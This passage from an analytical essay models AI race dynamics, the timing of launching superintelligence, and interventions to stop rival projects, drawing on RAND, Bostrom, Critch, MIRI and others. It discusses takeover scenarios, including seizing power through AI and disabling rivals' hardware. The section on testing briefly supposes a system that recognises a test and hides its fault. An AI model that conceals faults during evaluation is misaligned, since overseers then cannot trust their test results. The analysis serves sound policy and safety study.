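RAND's report describes this in words as a comparison between the risk and the first-mover advantage. The formula sets a lower threshold for restraint, because it depends on how much a country improves its expected prize by accelerating alone. In the example, the first-mover advantage, A − B, is 8, but restraint becomes stable once K exceeds 2.

Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases. If the rival accelerates, the choice is between 4 − K and 6 − K, and K cancels, as D does in Tan's model. The best response to a rival that is certain to race is therefore the same in both models, but they differ on whether its racing can be assumed.

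K cancels only because RAND's model assumes that one reckless project is as dangerous as two, which is one of its stated limitations. If K were 4 with one country accelerating and 7 with both, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 0 by holding back and −1 by accelerating too. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever its rival did.

Tan's thresholds can also show which kind of game two states are in. With a prize of 20, the kind of game depends on the residual risk.

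| Residual risk of each system | What each state wants to do |
|---|---|
| Above 95% | Hold back, even if the rival is about to deploy |
| 16% to 95% | Deploy if the rival will, and hold back if the rival will |
| 9% to 16% | Deploy whatever the rival does, though both would be better off if nobody did |
| Below 9% | Deploy, with a joint gain for the two states |

In the suicide region, mutual restraint would thus also be stable if each side trusted the other. The states face a true prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between 9 and 16 percent. This complicates validation, because lowering the risk can make an agreement harder to keep. At a residual risk of 30 percent, two states that trust each other have no reason to break an agreement. Once safety work has reduced the risk to 12 percent, each is tempted to deploy alone, and the agreement needs enforcement. The boundaries also depend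 on how much a state wants to win. One that values winning as highly as it fears catastrophe would deploy alone at any risk below about 50 percent.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too, because the assumptions that make winning attractive also make racing dangerous. A system able to overcome any army could destroy the state that lost control of it. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished, and whoever controlled the system could take over their own country.

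In their example, the United States nevertheless chooses to build a superintelligence. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards being at China's mercy as no better than extinction, so it accepts the 10 percent risk to avoid the 20 percent one. For humanity as a whole, holding back can be less risky. If a Chinese system would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk from holding back is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent risk from building.

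How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival is also holding back exceeds 1 in 9, or about 11 percent, so even unreliable inspections would give enough assurance. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to exceed 50 percent.

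Inspections can also reveal military secrets along with violations. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because building it would require huge data centres that are easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian ones. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

Other recent work also questions whether racing is inevitable. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that even a selfish competitor would not clearly benefit from going fast. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that leads to mutual sabotage. In Root's analysis, decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the dilemma worse, but adding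 cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. In the multi-round version of RAND's model, the prospect of future punishment can also support cooperation, but this effect weakens as AGI approaches because its arrival ends the game.

None of these models can establish what governments believe. Several American laboratories called for a slower pace in 2026, as one would expect from competitors in a trust dilemma, but calling for restraint is much easier than practising it. The front-runner should find out whether its rival is racing out of ambition or fear, because demonstrating restraint can reassure a frightened rival but gives an ambitious one more time to catch up.

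### When several actors can each go ahead

Even without competition, a group of developers may take more risk than its members think wise. If they all want the same thing, the one with the most optimistic estimate may still act and so decide for everyone. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the *unilateralist's curse*.

Suppose five independent actors can each carry out an intervention that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. With ten actors, it rises to 65 percent.

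Requiring a majority of the five to approve the intervention would lower the chance of a wrong approval to about 0.9 percent. Requiring unanimity would lower it to 1 in 100,000, but would also block good interventions. If each actor had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial intervention, at least one would veto it 41 percent of the time. These figures assume independent errors. Developers who rely on the same tests and read the same research will often make the same mistake. This makes the chance that at least one of them wrongly acts alone lower than 41 percent, and the chance that a majority wrongly approves higher than 0.9 percent.

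The curse also biases the front-runner's estimate of its own residual risk downward. Suppose five developers have systems with a true risk of 20 percent, but estimate it at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent. If they all use a threshold of 12 percent, only the developer with the 10 percent estimate acts, and the true risk is twice what it believes. A developer that is alone in thinking an intervention safe enough should therefore raise its risk estimate, especially if others could have acted and chose not to. Bostrom and his co-authors argue for a "principle of conformity", under which each actor gives weight to what the rest of the group would decide.

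The saviour premium and the curse are different problems, although Tan presents the premium as a formal version of the curse. The premium requires a rival that might deploy something worse, while the curse would remain even without rivalry, as long as several people judge separately and can each act alone. The curse is weaker if only one developer has a system capable of the intervention. But with leads as short as those in recent years, several others may soon have the same choice, and a front-runner that decides against the intervention cannot assume that the others will also decide against it.

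### Critch's objection to planning an intervention

Andrew Critch objects in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that if a laboratory intends to disable everyone else's AI hardware, other laboratories will fear, even before it acts, that it is about to destroy the world by mistake. They will hurry to "get there first" with interventions of their own. The laboratory also has to recruit people who are willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its managers may wonder whether those people will turn against them.

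In the running example, such a reaction would raise both λ and c. If rivals worked twice as fast and cut enough corners to raise their catastrophe risk from 40 to 60 percent, the front-runner's break-even risk would rise from 8 to 20 percent, and its total risk with the best timing would rise from 17 to 27 percent. If the rivals had already panicked, acting at the best time would still be much better than never acting. But giving up the plan would be better if doing so credibly would calm them and bring their catastrophe risk down to 25 percent.

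Critch still supports large changes, but proposes making them through a "pivotal process" in which several states and companies each carry out a part, so that no single institution would have to impose the change on the rest. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI.

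Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. His own example was to "burn all GPUs" (the chips used to train AI), which he chose to be frank about how scary such plans are.

The reply shows that dividing the work among many institutions does not make it voluntary, but it does not answer Critch's point about rivals' reactions. A coalition that includes the main rivals gives them less reason to panic than a single company's secret plan does, even if the coalition uses the same devices against countries that refuse to join. Much of that advantage disappears if the main rivals are outside. Secrecy is not a good substitute for including them, because a front-runner that hides its plan cannot negotiate over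 it, and a leak could cause the panic that secrecy was meant to prevent.

### The case for an enforced halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a more radical view of the danger of racing and reject the idea that the "good guys" should take the lead. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that modern methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that solving this problem would normally take a lot of trial and error, for which there is no room. The winner's good intentions would therefore make no difference. If q and c are both close to 1, the saviour premium D(c − q) is close to zero, and there is almost nothing to gain by arriving first.

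Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose an alternative for governments in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that a pause by both the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want a coalition led by the two countries to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, possibly for decades.

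The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that many near-frontier models exceeded in 2025, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would allow clusters of more than 16 top-end chips only at monitored sites. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. After five years, inspectors would have to look for data centres less than a two-hundredth as large. If a country insisted on building superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project.

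Someone who expects alignment to be very hard has a strong case for a halt. Such a person might put both q and c at 90 percent. If validation removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each month, the rate implied by Greenblatt's ten-year plan, a six-month lead lowers q only to 80 percent, while ten years lower it to 8 percent. If a halt kept the chance that a covert project deploys to 0.2 percent a month, the chance of one deploying within those ten years would be 21 percent. The total risk would be 26 percent, most of it from covert projects.

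This calculation assumes that safety research continues at the same rate without access to more advanced systems. Ten years would lower q only to 71 percent at the slowest of the earlier estimates, 0.2 percent a month. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last longer because nobody knows how hard the problem is. They also doubt that early AGI systems could safely do the alignment research.

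They call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that industries such as nuclear power take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. But a halt can fail too, and every available option may carry a risk above 10 percent, as in the calculation above. Scher and colleagues recognise that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. They also concede that, even under an agreement, leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project would build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

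## Whose losses count: expected value for people alive now and for future generations

Scher and colleagues find even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Bostrom calculates that people alive today could gain from launching superintelligence even if the risk of extinction were as high as 97 percent. The figures differ so much largely because they are based on different losses. Bostrom counts only the years that people alive today can expect to live, and nearly all of these people will die within a century without superintelligence. Counting future generations as well makes the loss from extinction far larger and the loss from a delay very small by comparison.

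The running example's break-even risk of 8 percent is based only on probabilities of catastrophe, so calculating it doesn't require choosing whose losses count. Counting years of life or future generations changes that figure little while a rival is close, but it can determine whether the front-runner should intervene at all.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy when

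(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any q below 97.1 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. During the wait they die at a rate m of 2.5 percent a year (1 in 40), and after a successful launch at a rate n of about 0.07 percent (1 in 1,400). The formula for the best launch date in Bostrom's appendix implies a break-even risk of

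q* = (m − n) / (m + r)

This is nearly the same as Binder's formula, with ordinary deaths in place of extinction. If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and q* is 97 percent again. Otherwise q* is lower, as the table shows for several rates of progress and starting risks.

| Risk removed per year | Break-even risk | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
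| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31. That looks like a slip, because his formula gives 31.)

Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and progress is slow. Validation in the running example proceeds at 20 percent a month, which is faster than most of these rates. With no rival, existing people would do best if the front-runner validated for 17 months and then launched at a risk of 1 percent.

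### Discounting and risk aversion

The 97 percent cut-off treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to one next year. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400-year life expectancy is worth only about 33 years, and the 40-year one about 18. The cut-off for launching now rather than never then drops by more than half. Bostrom also considers a life after launch that is twice as good as life today, and people who dislike gambling with their lives. His formulas give these cut-offs:

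| What people value | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Every year equally | 97% |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after a launch | 72% |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 61% |

Discounting also lengthens some waits. If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 1 percent of it per year, discounting changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If safety work removes half the risk or more each year, discounting barely matters. Discounting can even favour launching sooner if life after a launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

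Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. To account for this risk aversion, he uses a standard formula in which a parameter, γ, sets how quickly extra years lose value. At his main value of 0.26, which comes from research in health economics, doubling a life makes it about 67 percent more valuable, so people are somewhat more cautious. But if γ were 1 or more, the same formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, and no risk would be low enough to justify launching today. The amount of risk he accepts therefore depends on people continuing to value additional centuries quite highly, which nobody has been able to observe.

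People alive today would not all prefer the same launch date either. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the formula gives a break-even risk of 48 percent for someone with ten years left and 13 percent for someone with sixty. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date for society as a whole earlier.

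### Fast to the capability, then a pause

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the finished system exists today and safety progress slows in stages.

| Stage | Length | Risk removed per year | Share of the starting risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 3 | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | No limit | 2% | – |

With discounting and moderate risk aversion, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when a stage ends, because the reason to keep waiting weakens abruptly then.

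Bostrom also asks whether people should hurry to build the system, and he generally advises building it quickly and then pausing before launch. Suppose it would normally take five years to build, during which safety researchers remove 5 percent of the risk each year. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than normal. A month of safety work on the finished system reduces risk more than a month of work before it exists. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the best launch date is 2.2 years later than normal.

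The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous life is during it. If nearly finished AI systems doubled the death rate, for instance by spreading biological weapons, the best pause in the first scenario for a starting risk of 20 percent would shrink from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If a medical breakthrough let people live as long as they would after a successful launch, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

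A nearby rival also shortens the pause. Bostrom's stages correspond to an r of 10 percent a month at first and 2.4 percent a month in the following year, both much lower than in the running example. If the example's front-runner made progress at these rates, it should act after 3.6 months, with a residual risk of 21 percent and a total risk of 24 percent.

### Why stopping rivals may not help people alive now

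Bostrom models the launch of a superintelligence that brings radically better medicine. He discusses rivals in the text but does not include them in the models. On his numbers, an intervention that only stops other projects could even leave existing people worse off in expectation.

Suppose a rival is about to deploy a superintelligence with a 40 percent chance of killing everyone and a 60 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. The average person can expect 0.6 × 1,400 = 840 years. If the front-runner stops the rival and nobody builds superintelligence afterwards, that falls to 40 years, so even a risk-free intervention would reduce the average person's expected life by 800 years. Stopping the rival would increase expected life only if a safe superintelligence followed within about 21 years.

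With a 3 percent discount rate, the comparison is much closer. The rival's gamble is worth about 20 discounted years and ordinary life about 18, so an intervention that also led to superintelligence a decade or two later could easily be worth more. Someone who cares about future generations would favour the intervention in either case, because it removes a 40 percent risk of losing them all, and a few decades of delay would barely affect them.

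On this view, a front-runner that wants to justify an intervention by its benefits to living people therefore has to say what it would do after stopping its rivals, because stopping them is not enough to justify the intervention.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view. In 2003 he estimated that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling other stars, even if each star in our supercluster of galaxies could support only ten billion people. He called such losses "astronomical waste".

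Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than hurrying, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay lasts for years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, 1 percent of it is 10 million years. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He noted at the time that those who care only about people alive now should put more weight on speed, since those people might otherwise die before the benefits arrive. His 2026 paper analyzes the question from that perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later.

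The 10-million-year figure can easily mislead the front-runner, because it compares risk with a delay whose only downside is lost time. If a rival may destroy the world during the delay, the impersonal view gives no general reason to wait. The value of the future multiplies both sides of the break-even condition, rq = λ(c − q), so it cancels, whether the future contains ten billion people or a trillion times as many. A larger future makes it more important to choose the safer path without changing which path is safer.

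Dangers other than AI also make delay risky. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, built a simple model of whether faster AI development would increase extinction risk overall. It used a survey at a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. The model assumes that safely developed AI makes the other risks negligible. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, the remaining 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. A year of delay is then worthwhile only if it removes at least that much AI risk, which is about a thirtieth of the 5 points. Bostrom also cites a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster economic growth can improve humanity's long-run chances of survival even if it raises the risk at first. Faster growth shortens the period when people can build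 dangerous technologies but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

The next table applies both views to the front-runner, using its starting risk of 30 percent and validation rate of 20 percent a month. It assumes that a successful intervention leads directly to a superintelligence that cures people and removes the other dangers.

| Danger during the wait | Break-even risk, existing people only | Break-even risk, all future generations |
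|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths only | 1.0% (17 months) | Below one in a billion (8.5 years) |
| Ordinary deaths and GiveWell's non-AI extinction risk | 1.1% (17 months) | 0.07% (2.5 years) |
| Ordinary deaths and the example's rival | 8.7% (6.2 months) | 8.0% (6.6 months) |

The two views lead to launch dates that are years apart if there is no rival, but less than two weeks apart with the example's rival. The rival adds a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each month (5 percent times 40 percent), while an average person's monthly chance of dying from ordinary causes is about 0.2 percent. Even someone with only ten years left to live should want the front-runner to wait until its risk has fallen to 11 percent. People who disagree about the moral value of future generations can agree on roughly when to launch if they agree about the rival.

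(The 8.5 years in the first row assume that validation keeps removing risk at the same rate down to one in a billion, which no real project could achieve or verify.)

The value of the future cancels out of the comparison only if the front-runner's catastrophe and the rival's would be equally permanent. Suppose a failure of the front-runner's system would kill everyone, while the rival's deployment carries a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and a 20 percent chance of killing half the population and leaving the survivors to rebuild. Existing people would then face the equivalent of a 30 percent chance of death from the rival's deployment, and the front-runner's break-even risk for them would be 6 percent, leaving aside deaths from ordinary causes. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, only the 20 percent chance of extinction matters, and the break-even risk is 4 percent,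 so the impersonal view favours more validation in this case.

### Growth against extinction

Governments may value AI more for prosperity than for medicine. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

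A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, with a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, and the planner cares about the standard of living people have reached when the AI stops. The planner should stop the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 percent risk of losing that life then offsets a 10 percent gain in consumption. If a year of life starts out worth six times a year's consumption, the stopping date depends on the parameter θ. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and when θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

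| θ | Years before stopping | Consumption compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never stops | Grows without limit | 100% in the end |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

At a θ of 2 or 3, people soon have most of what money can give them and more to lose by dying. At a θ of 0.5, consumption grows fast enough to outweigh the shrinking chance of survival, so the planner keeps taking the risk until everyone is dead. Many people would reject expected value, or at least that value of θ, rather than accept this advice.

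*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the annual risk of extinction rises as AI makes people richer. When θ is well above 1, the model's planner would essentially never choose the world with transformative AI, however much faster its economy grew. When θ is around or below 1, the planner tolerates much more risk, and faster growth makes AI more attractive. Impatience has mixed effects, because an impatient planner cares less about both future extinction and future wealth.

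In Jones's model, the planner accepts far more risk if AI also reduces death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. If a launch doubled everyone's remaining life and changed nothing else, a person who valued each year equally would accept up to a 50 percent chance of dying for it. The value of longer lives explains much of the gap between economists' cautious results and Bostrom's bold ones. For a front-runner whose intervention would bring wealth but no cures, the cautious results are the better guide.

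### Objections to counting only existing people

The mathematician Olle Häggström calls such arguments for speed abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!* (Häggström, 2026), he objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, although many people alive now care about them. Bostrom does consider people's concern for each other, and suggests that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But concern for people not yet born is not offset in this way, because they cannot want an earlier launch for the sake of people alive now.

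Häggström also thinks the paper substitutes well-being for what people want. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a 1,000-year life. He points out that in some cases the paper recommends launching at a 95 percent risk. In the basic timing table, this happens only when safety work achieves nothing, and a 3 percent discount rate reverses the recommendation. His guess about the average person is untested, but if he is right, the paper's estimate of risk aversion is much too low. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

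Bostrom explicitly sets the impersonal view aside. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown the policies that readers take from his calculations. Bostrom answered similar complaints in the online discussion of the paper. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but regards it as one component of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", and thinks it is worth working out what each faction would want. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on possible people in the distant future. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. That seems right, and even a little concern can change the answer a great deal.

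Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best choice for existing people is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32 percent, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. Another reader proposed a variant in which existing people give up a tenth of their life expectancy, here 77 years, for the sake of later generations. They could then wait almost 22 years, which would halve the risk at launch to 16 percent.

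Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter objected that the go/no-go model would therefore justify killing 97 percent of people for certain if the other 3 percent got 1,400 years of life each. Nearly everyone would find that plan monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to a 97 percent chance of extinction, because it leaves survivors. The commenter concluded that accepting such a chance of extinction must be at least as bad as the killing.

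Bostrom replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers match. The killing would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

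His distinction between killing people and allowing them to die does little to excuse a front-runner that plans an intervention. The front-runner would be choosing to carry out a specific operation at a specific time, knowing it might kill everyone, so it could hardly describe the deaths as a side effect of letting technology develop.

### Counting a rival's victory as a loss

As the discussion of competition showed, a government that dreads a rival's safe success will accept more risk. Let w be how bad that success is, compared with a catastrophe. The break-even risk becomes

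q* = λ(c + w(1 − c)) / (r + λ)

If w is 30 percent, this is 0.05 × (0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.25, or 11.6 percent, compared with 8 percent when w is zero. The front-runner acts after 4.8 months instead of 6.6. The actual chance of catastrophe rises by only about half a percentage point, to just under 18 percent.

Even a weight of 30 percent, which treats a rival's safe victory as 30 percent as bad as everyone dying, implies a drastic choice. Someone who accepts that weight should be indifferent between a certain safe victory for the rival and a gamble with a 70 percent chance that the front-runner wins safely and a 30 percent chance that everyone dies. Officials who say that losing the race would be "almost as bad" as a catastrophe should be asked whether they would take the gamble if the chance of everyone dying were 80 or 90 percent.

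Those who would gain most from the front-runner's victory are the most likely to share this valuation. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly warns about selfish actors. A leader who expects to lose power, or worse, if a rival wins also has reason to accept more risk than humanity should.

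Most of humanity belongs to neither side. If a country with 4 percent of the world's population gives a rival's victory a weight of 30 percent and everyone else is indifferent, the average weight is 1.2 percent and the break-even risk is 8.1 percent. People in the rival's country would probably regard the front-runner's victory as the loss. If people elsewhere think both victories are equally bad, the break-even risk is exactly 8 percent again, because they suffer the same loss whichever project succeeds. These people would have a strong reason to prefer an agreement that prevents either victory.

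Everyone has reason to share one version of this fear, which is that a rival whose system works perfectly might use it to establish a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes outcomes that permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, so such a tyranny could count as a catastrophe even on the impersonal view. If 10 percent of the rival's safe successes led to one, c would rise from 40 to 46 percent and the break-even risk from 8 to 9.2 percent. But the front-runner would have to judge itself by the same standard, because a company or government that had just disabled every competing AI project could also seize permanent power. If it were as likely as the rival to do so, the break-even risk from misalignment would return to 8 percent.

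A front-runner that includes its rival's victory in the calculation should therefore state the weight it gives that outcome separately from its estimate of c. An outside reviewer could then see that the front-runner would accept 3.6 percentage points of the proposed 11.6 percent risk only to make sure that its own side wins.

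## When waiting keeps options open and when it loses them

An intervention cannot be undone, and many people feel that an irreversible act should meet a stricter standard than a reversible one. Economists gave this feeling a formal basis in 1974 while studying whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, showed that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation is too favourable to irreversible development if people will know more later, because it leaves out option value, the extra value of still being able to choose.

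### A valley and a dam

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. If a planner develops a piece of land in the first period, it stays developed, but a planner who preserves it can choose again in the second period, knowing what the land is worth.

Suppose a dam would earn 5 in the first period and 60 in the second. Left alone, the valley is worth nothing in the first period and either 100 or nothing in the second, with equal probability. A planner who compares only averages would build at once, because the dam earns 65 in total and the valley is worth 50 on average. But a planner who waits can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 100 and build the dam if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore worth (100 + 60)/2 = 80 on average, which is more than the 65 from building at once.

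Arrow and Fisher's option value is the average of the best choices minus the best of the averages:

E[max(dam, valley)] − max(E[dam], E[valley]) = 80 − 60 = 20

Option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even a planner who is indifferent to risk should wait in this example.

The 80 is itself an expected value. The planner who built at once miscalculated expected value by leaving out a choice that waiting would have provided. Option value is therefore consistent with maximizing expected value. Anyone who adds a safety margin for irreversibility to a calculation that already includes future choices counts the same benefit twice. Any further caution needs a different justification, such as a precautionary rule.

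Building at once can be better than waiting even when the option value is positive. If the dam earned 25 in the first period, building at once would be worth 85, although the option value would still be 20.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and makes one product a year forever. The product sells for 120 this year and, from next year on, for either 180 or 60, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now earns an expected profit of 320. Waiting a year to decide raises the expected profit to 445, because the firm will build only if the price rises.

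Fisher argued that Arrow and Fisher's option value is equivalent to Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reports that two other economists later corrected this, and explains the difference. Arrow and Fisher's option value measures the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measures the gain from being able to wait, so it is zero when acting now is best. With the more profitable dam, the first is 20 and the second is zero. A front-runner whose advisers say waiting has positive option value should ask which of the two they mean.

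The firm also has two advantages over the front-runner. If the price falls, it can walk away and lose nothing, and no competitor can take its opportunity during the year.

### One test before the intervention

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the front-runner's system contains a fault. Its residual risk, q, is 40 percent with the fault and 2 percent without it. A three-month test would show whether the fault is there. As in the running example, the rival hazard λ is 5 percent a month and the rival's catastrophe risk c is 40 percent, but here the test is the only validation.

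Acting now carries an average risk of 21 percent. If the front-runner tests first, there is a 13.9 percent chance that a rival deploys during the three months, so the total risk is

0.139 × 0.40 + 0.861 × (average risk after the test)

If the front-runner can detect the fault but not fix it, the average risk after the test is still 21 percent, because acting with a faulty system is as dangerous as leaving matters to the rival. The total risk is 23.6 percent, so the test makes things worse even though it is perfectly accurate. If engineers can repair the fault within the same three months and cut the faulty system's risk to 10 percent, the average risk after the test is 6 percent and the total is 10.7 percent.

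| Case | Act now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repair the fault | 21% | 23.6% |
| A repair lowers the risk to 10% | 21% | 10.7% |
| No repair, but the fault means a 60% risk | 31% | 23.6% |
| No repair, but the rival's catastrophe risk is 20% | 21% | 12.3% |

The last two rows show that information can be valuable even if it doesn't lead to a repair. In both, abandoning the intervention is safer than going ahead with a faulty system, so a bad result leads to a safer decision.

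According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on cost-benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility change the usual decision rule only if there is also an opportunity to learn. The front-runner also needs a better option if it learns bad news. Even a repair that cut the risk from 40 percent to just under 34 percent would justify waiting the three months.

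The test also does not have to be very reliable. If the repair lowers the risk to 10 percent, the test is worth running if it detects the fault more than about a fifth of the time. But if the system recognises the test and hides the fault every time, the total risk is 23.6 percent again.

Traeger's exact rule gives the same answers. Under this rule, the front-runner should act now only if that beats never acting by more than the combined value of a later chance to act and of learning. In the example, acting now beats never acting by 19 percentage points, and a chance to act in three months without new information is worth about 16. If nobody can repair the fault, learning adds nothing, and the front-runner should act now because 19 is more than 16. If someone can repair it, learning adds 13 points, and the front-runner should test because the total of about 29 is more than 19.

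### Repeated tests

In practice, validation is more likely to produce a series of weak clues than one definite answer. Bostrom's model with safety tests shows how such clues add up. It starts with seven equally likely risk levels and adds a test each time the risk falls by 20 percent.

The decision-maker learns a lot from the first test alone. If the finished system exists at the start, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 percent to 40 by the time of that test. Passing lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and failing raises it to 64.

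Bostrom calculated the best policy by working backwards from a final date and compared it with the best launch date that could be fixed in advance. The table covers four of his eight scenarios, with waiting times counted from when the system exists.

| Scenario | Average wait, fixed date | Average wait, with tests | Risk at launch, fixed date | Risk at launch, with tests | Gain in expected utility |
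|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System exists today | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| The same, but later safety work is faster | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| System arrives in 5 years | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| System arrives in 20 years, after faster safety work | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Tests improve the expected outcome in every scenario, but they don't always lead to a later or safer launch. In the second scenario, the decision-maker launches two years earlier on average and accepts slightly more risk, because some systems do well enough in the tests that waiting longer isn't worthwhile.

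The policy also leads to different waits for safe and dangerous systems, which a fixed date cannot do. In the first scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that starts with a 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for one that starts with a 99 percent risk. After 8.9 years, the second system still has a risk of about 38 percent.

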